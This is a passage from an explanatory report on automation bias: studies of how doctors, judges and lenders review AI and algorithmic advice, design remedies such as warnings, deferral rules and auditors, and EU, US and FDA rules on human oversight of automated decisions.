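A warning can help if it appears more often on wrong advice than on right advice. Suppose a tool gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer who decides a case afresh is right 70% of the time. Reconsidering every case would lower the total to 700. Suppose instead that a warning marks 140 of the 200 errors and 80 of the 800 right answers, and the reviewer reconsiders only those. The reviewer would fix 98 errors and spoil 24 right answers, for a total of 874. If the warning marked 220 cases at random, the total would fall to about 778.

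Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

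The light's colour depended on how three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. This requires three extra model queries per case and takes almost none of the physician's time.

The two parts of the warning probably affect physicians differently. The general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more suspicious, but only the traffic light can show them which recommendation to suspect. The trial never tested the two separately, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The overall score doesn't show whether physicians only caught more errors or also rejected more good advice.

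Planted errors may be unusually easy for the checking models to spot. One of the three checkers was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that wrote the recommendations. It had no particular tendency to make the errors that a researcher inserted, but it might share ChatGPT's own mistakes and rate them highly. The physician would then see a green light when they most needed a warning. A trial with the model's natural errors would be a harder and more useful test.

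### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also just make the advice more convincing. Xu and colleagues saw the second effect clearly among 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. This is how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

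| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation kept people from rejecting correct advice, the more it also kept them from correcting wrong advice. The written explanation still gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, the written explanation would no longer be better than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

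The 153 doctors had a much harder task, naming the skin condition from a photograph. An MIT article by Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that wrong advice did not mislead them. But they had little accuracy to lose, since they were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. They seem to have had more trouble accepting right advice. With the AI, their first choice was right in about a third of cases, while the AI itself was right in nearly four fifths. They must therefore have put another condition first in more than half of the cases the AI got right.

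Doctors did best with the prediction alone, as Zewe also writes, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanation could be chance (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 20.7). The written explanations seemed to make doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. That could help a clinic decide which diagnoses a colleague should review, even if the explanations don't improve the first doctor's answer.

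Earlier studies of explanations also had mixed results. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model's advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning raised clinicians' trust and confidence but did not clearly improve their accuracy. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found higher accuracy with explanations than with predictions alone.

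The result was plausibly better because a dermatologist can look at the mole and check whether the feature in the explanation is there. The microloan evaluators who improved on an algorithm could also check its explanations, by seeing when its recommendation contradicted the reasons given. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one even if the border is regular.

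### Giving each case to the better decision-maker

Instead of having a person review everything, an institution can give each case to whoever is expected to do less harm on it. This is called a deferral rule. For a case with probability *p* of the outcome, let *M* be the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Software that doesn't flag the case has an expected loss of *p*·*M*, and software that does flag it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*F*. If it always makes the cheaper choice:

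**software's expected loss = the smaller of *p*·*M* and (1 − *p*)·*F***

A person who misses a share *m* of true cases, raises a false alarm in a share *f* of the others, and needs time worth *t* has:

**person's expected loss = *p*·*m*·*M* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F* + *t***

Under the rule, the case goes to whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose a missed case of sepsis is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, so *M* is 10 and *F* is 1. A clinician misses 20% of sepsis cases and treats 15% of patients who don't have sepsis, and the clinician's time adds 0.1 to the loss.

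| Chance of sepsis | Software's better choice | Software's loss | Clinician's loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Don't treat | 0.20 | 0.29 | Software |
| 8% | Don't treat | 0.80 | 0.40 | Clinician |
| 20% | Treat | 0.80 | 0.62 | Clinician |
| 50% | Treat | 0.50 | 1.18 | Software |

The clinician should take the cases with a predicted risk between about 3% and 26%. The software is least certain at 50%, but given the harm each error does here, treating is clearly the right choice at that point. Sending those cases to a clinician who misses one case in five would make outcomes worse. If both errors were equally harmful, the clinician's range would be 26% to 71%. A rule that sends every case near 50% to a person therefore makes sense only when the two errors are about equally harmful.

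Deferral does well on the test of right and wrong advice because people can't override the software's correct answers outside the chosen range, and inside it their corrections should outweigh their mistakes. This works only if the institution knows the person's error rates for each range of scores. Their average could be misleading, because they may be excellent on typical cases and poor on the ones the software would send them. If the clinician in the example missed half of sepsis cases instead of a fifth, the range sent to them would shrink to about 5% to 13%.

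To learn those rates, the hospital needs people to judge a random sample of cases without the software, and then a reliable check of which patients had sepsis. A court or lender would also face the problem of selective labels. The software's probabilities must also be well calibrated, and a person's error rates can change once they see only difficult cases.

Few institutions have all of this information, but a rough division of work can still succeed. The best evidence from practice is MASAI, which used software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram and succeeded without estimating each radiologist's error rate. Everett and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who trained a model to detect breast cancer that had spread, to be especially accurate on cases that pathologists tended to get wrong, and to learn when to request a pathologist's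 opinion.

### Withholding unreliable advice

A milder version leaves every decision to the person but hides advice that is likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records. A second model, the auditor, predicted which of the first model's outputs were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system withheld them. The researchers tried three versions of the auditor.

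The results for a realistic model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center show when this helps. The figures are AUCs:

| | Return visits after discharge | Death or intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.905 | 0.772 |
| Model alone | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Clinician sees all advice | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Clinician sees only advice that passes the audit | 0.905–0.914 | 0.773–0.784 |

Withholding advice prevented a large loss when clinicians were better than the model, but it eliminated about half or more of the gain when the model was better. An auditor is therefore most useful when clinicians outperform the model, and in that case the tool perhaps shouldn't be advising them.

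No clinicians took part in the study. The researchers took the original decisions from the records and assumed that clinicians accept advice only when it predicts a worse outcome. They also assumed that clinicians always accept such advice about certain patients, such as elderly ones, and accept it 20% of the time for the rest. Real clinicians might override some of the bad advice themselves, which would leave fewer errors for the auditor to prevent. Brown and colleagues also warn that people could come to assume that any advice they see is right, and so check it less. They add that an auditor that nobody updates will let more errors through as conditions change.

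### Changing who is responsible

If people follow or reject advice partly to avoid blame, changing who is blamed might change their decisions. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians in China and ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam. Each physician gave a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 with an explanation, and could change their answer if the two differed.

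| Responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59% |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% |
| Shared equally between physician and AI developers | 50% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 72% |

Making physicians fully responsible barely changed accuracy. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered it, but that result was not statistically significant. The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

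Physicians who shared responsibility and those who got the reminder had similar initial accuracy and changed their answers about equally often, but final accuracy was 22 points higher in the reminder group. The reminder therefore seems to have helped physicians choose when to change their minds, rather than just making them more or less willing to do so. It required only a prompt in cases of disagreement.

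It's hard to see why a short reminder would have such a large effect. Each group had only 24 physicians, nobody faced real liability, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants felt responsible. Liu and Wu also point out that physicians might start to ignore the reminder as they do other alerts. The reminder should be tested in a larger trial in a clinic before a hospital relies on it.

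### Learning from overrides

The remedies described so far act before or during the decision. An institution can also record when people override the algorithm's advice and use the outcomes to change later overrides. This practice is common in lending but has had little direct testing.

**Recorded reasons.** Asking for a reason makes every override a little harder, so on its own it could reduce good overrides as well as bad ones. It may reduce neither if "flight risk" is accepted as a reason, as it was in Kentucky. The record becomes useful when someone compares the reasons with the outcomes. At the Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back, such a comparison, using real loans, helped to separate useful soft information from likely favouritism.

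A log should also record what the person thought before seeing the advice. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a doctor already agreed with the advice or gave in to it.

**Second opinions.** Xu and colleagues suggest asking another person for an opinion when the AI substantially changes someone's assessment. Everett and colleagues' trial shows roughly how much extra work this could involve. When doctors gave their own answer first, consulting the AI raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12. A colleague reviewing every case in which the score changed would have seen 64 cases (44%), including the 12 in which it fell. If each change counted equally, a colleague who corrected all 12 but reversed 13 of the improvements would have done more harm than good.

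A hospital could lower the cost by asking for second opinions only in the most serious cases. Similarly, in the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read the mammograms of only the 7% of women with the highest scores.

Laboratory evidence that feedback on results helps is promising but tentative. Coaching and peer comparisons at Penda's Kenyan clinics provide evidence from practice, but the gain was in how often clinicians acted on mostly good advice, not in whether they caught bad advice.

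Feedback can also make judges too strict if it covers only the mistakes they can see. To correct this, the court would have to report how many of the people the judge released did well, and estimate how many of those detained would have done well if released.

**Limits on harmful overrides.** If some people's overrides reliably make decisions worse, the institution can require them to get approval or stop them from overriding at all. The study of 62 bail judges suggests how much this could achieve. On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 points higher under the judges than under the tool. They were 3.5 points higher under the weaker group of judges and 1.5 points lower under the rest. If judges in both groups had similar caseloads, nearly four fifths of them were in the weaker group. Making only those judges follow the tool's ranking would then lower misconduct by about 2.7 points.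 Making every judge follow it would lower misconduct by 2.4 points, because the better judges would do worse.

Identifying the weaker judges is harder, because the estimates for individuals were imprecise. Suppose overrides help when more than half of them reject wrong advice, but only 40% of a reviewer's overrides do. By a standard sample-size calculation, detecting this reliably would take about 190 overrides with known outcomes. A reviewer who overrides 18% of recommendations would need more than 1,000 cases to reach that number, and many more if half of the outcomes are missing. If only 30% of the reviewer's overrides rejected wrong advice, about 50 overrides would be enough.

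It may be easier to limit the circumstances in which people override. The Chinese lender could send applications from an officer's home area to a different officer at almost no cost. But these were only 5% of loans, and they were associated with a loss of 1.00 yuan per 100 lent, so the lender could expect to gain at most about 0.05 yuan per 100 across all loans. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues approved 41% of loans, with an associated loss of 0.70 yuan per 100. If falling behind caused that loss, removing the screen that shows everyone's progress could gain the lender up to 0.29 yuan per 100 across all loans, more than the 0.21 that officers contribute on average.

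## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

Several laws treat software that advises a person differently from software that decides alone, which can limit how hospitals, courts and lenders arrange human review. The rules for advice are usually lighter, on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the software's mistakes, so they protect people only if the reviewer does.

### Decisions made "solely" by software

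The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on people or affect them about as seriously, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

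The word "solely" is easy to get around. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, much as Cigna's doctors did with insurance claims, and then argue that a person had decided. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates scores and that its clients make the decisions.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took the second position in a case that reached the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The judges reasoned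 that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling makes a score's legal status depend on how people use it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on a factual finding about how banks behave. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants and another refuses 60, the same score could be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second. The Court gave no figure for the threshold. The second bank's loan officers also don't have to judge applicants well. A bank that approved 40 of every 100 low scorers by lottery would depend less on the score than the first bank does, but its applicants would be no better protected.

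### A right to an explanation

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what people are entitled to learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

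The Court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the software actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand either. It might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that an applicant would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see.

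This right to an explanation could improve some decisions, because applicants know things about themselves that neither the software nor a reviewer can see. Someone who learns that they were refused because of three missed payments can point out that two of them belong to a person with the same name. An explanation helps much less with errors that appear only across many cases, such as a badly calibrated score. It also helps only people who ask for it and then contest the decision, which Cigna expected few of its patients to do.

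### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that, with the new wording, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states' governments have objected to this. A compromise text from April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception. An automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter to lenders, since a loan officer could in principle decide almost any application. Applicants could still ask for human intervention after an automatic refusal.

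The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Until they agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The AI Act and automation bias

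Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also covers software that only advises. Companies that make "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges interpret facts and law.

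Awareness is probably the least useful of these requirements. In experiments, neither a course on AI nor a warning about bias kept professionals from following flawed advice. A company could help the overseer more by marking the outputs most likely to be wrong, as the traffic-light signals for ChatGPT's recommendations did. Article 14 allows such signals but doesn't specifically require them.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to set new dates for the high-risk rules (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and they adopted the change in June. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, which can include medical devices.

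### Risk scores at sentencing

American courts have allowed risk scores at sentencing because a judge still decides. The leading case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS was unfair because he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy while the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must carry warnings, including that COMPAS relies on data about groups and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

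These conditions seem unlikely to improve many decisions. The warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to identify which scores are wrong. A judge can also easily meet the requirement for independent reasons even when the score has changed the sentence. Suppose a judge would have given a defendant four years, but gives six after seeing a high score. The judge can justify the six years by citing the defendant's long criminal record, which probably raised the score.

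Indiana's Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), leaving the weight of the scores to trial judges' "sound discernment and discretion". Both courts treated discretion as a safeguard without requiring evidence that judges use it well. Later research in Virginia found that judges often used their discretion, with no detectable gain in public safety.

### When medical software counts as a device

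The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, decision support software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision with recommendations. Fourth, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

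The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. Software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses images. An alert about an interaction between two drugs is usually not a device if the doctor can see the basis for it.

Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's analysis of the January 6 version, says such software can be considered "non-device", but in the January 29 text the FDA promises only not to enforce the rules. An agency can withdraw that promise more easily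 than Congress can change the law. An article in the National Law Review adds that the FDA doesn't say how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

The guidance illustrates the policy with pairs of similar tools:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future heart problem from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
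| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action |

The examples in each pair differ mostly in urgency. The FDA reasons that a clinician with little time is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. By that reasoning, a sepsis alert would be a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has never made clear which decisions are "time critical". The examples in the table treat 24 hours as time critical and 90 days as not, but they don't show where the cutoff falls between the two.

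The January 29 text of the FDA's guidance discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. It defines the bias, describes errors of commission and omission, and says that the bias increases when people must act urgently. This supports Cooley's account, which is that the discussion moved there from the third criterion. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says instead that the FDA removed the discussion and thereby widened the range of software that escapes regulation. Since software has to meet all four criteria to escape regulation, moving the discussion doesn't by itself exempt more products.

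Cooley also complains that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but experiments with radiologists and physicians now provide more relevant evidence that the FDA's concern is justified.

The bigger problem is that the fourth criterion equates the chance to review a recommendation with a useful review. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language. This may help a hospital choose a product, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether the advice about the next patient is wrong. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the particular patient, which is more promising because it gives the doctor a specific reason to doubt the advice.

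Software that meets all four criteria doesn't need FDA clearance before it goes on sale, so a hospital may be the first independent party to test it. If doctors don't catch the software's errors, these lighter rules leave patients at greater risk.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law relies less on the human reviewer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or software made it. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to name the main factors, such as a short credit history, and not just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, if the software passes a borderline application to a loan officer who then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's own assessment.

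An applicant can use these reasons to find a mistake in the file, but not to tell whether the lender's policy puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 150 of 1,000 from another, all because of short credit histories. Every letter could be accurate, yet no applicant could tell from theirs that the first group was refused at twice the rate. A loan officer who reviews one file at a time could easily miss it too.

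Disparate-impact claims are meant for this situation. They challenge a policy that is neutral on its face but unjustifiably harms a protected group, and they require no proof that the lender intended to discriminate. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 ended such claims under Regulation B. Lenders still may not deliberately treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.

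Other laws still allow some disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Some states also have their own laws, so protection for someone who wants a car loan or a credit card now depends more on where they live. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its AI underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

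The AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024 applied more broadly than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covered important decisions in which AI was a "substantial factor", so a lender couldn't avoid it by adding a token reviewer. People who received an unfavourable decision would get the main reasons, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

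### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the laboratory study of bail predictions with Chen, argues that laws like these can do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals, and sorted them by what they asked of people:

| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
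|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People usually override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The policies don't define it, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't help |

Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, rather than the officials who bought the tool or the company that sold it.

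Some of the documents in the survey use human discretion this way. The company behind COMPAS acknowledged that its tool could make mistakes and said that staff should override it when appropriate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse, said that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

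The first claim now looks somewhat too strong. Green himself cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. More recent research has found other people who improve on their tools, including endoscopists, evaluators of small loans and a minority of bail judges. Some people can therefore oversee software, but many laws wrongly assume that people in general can.

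The second claim is harder to test. The documents show that agencies and companies use human oversight to defend their tools, but not that an agency would have rejected a faulty tool without that defence. In *Loomis*, probably the best example for Green, the court accepted a tool with known weaknesses partly because judges could disagree with it.

### Testing whether review is real

Regulators ask whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator has said that a decision a person merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put a version of this test into law, treating a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it.

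Green finds three common requirements in the policies that call for meaningful review. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. An auditor could check some of this from an organisation's records. Cigna's bulk denials would clearly fail to meet these requirements, and naviHealth's staff might lack the required authority if they risked discipline for departing from the tool's estimates.

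A reviewer can pass a test of meaningful involvement and still make decisions worse. The 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority to disagree with their tool and did so, but most of them did worse than the tool would have done alone. The test can identify review in name only, but finding out whether real review helps requires data on outcomes.

### Making the institution responsible

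Green proposes regulating the institution's choice to use a tool, rather than relying on the person who sees its output. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

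The OCC's guidance of 1997, now withdrawn, similarly asked banks for evidence that their overrides worked, though without the public review.

The proposal puts the burden on the institution, which can collect outcomes from thousands of cases, while a judge or doctor sees only a few. But it would keep some helpful tools out of use, at least for a while. Many courts are too small to run a convincing trial of a tool, and unaided judges will keep making mistakes while they wait for evidence. Courts could share results from larger trials, although a tool that works in one place may be badly calibrated in another.

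Evidence helps only if officials wait for it. Dane County ran the kind of trial that Green's proposal would encourage, but adopted the PSA before the results were available. Even after a tool was approved, someone would have to check it again whenever conditions changed.
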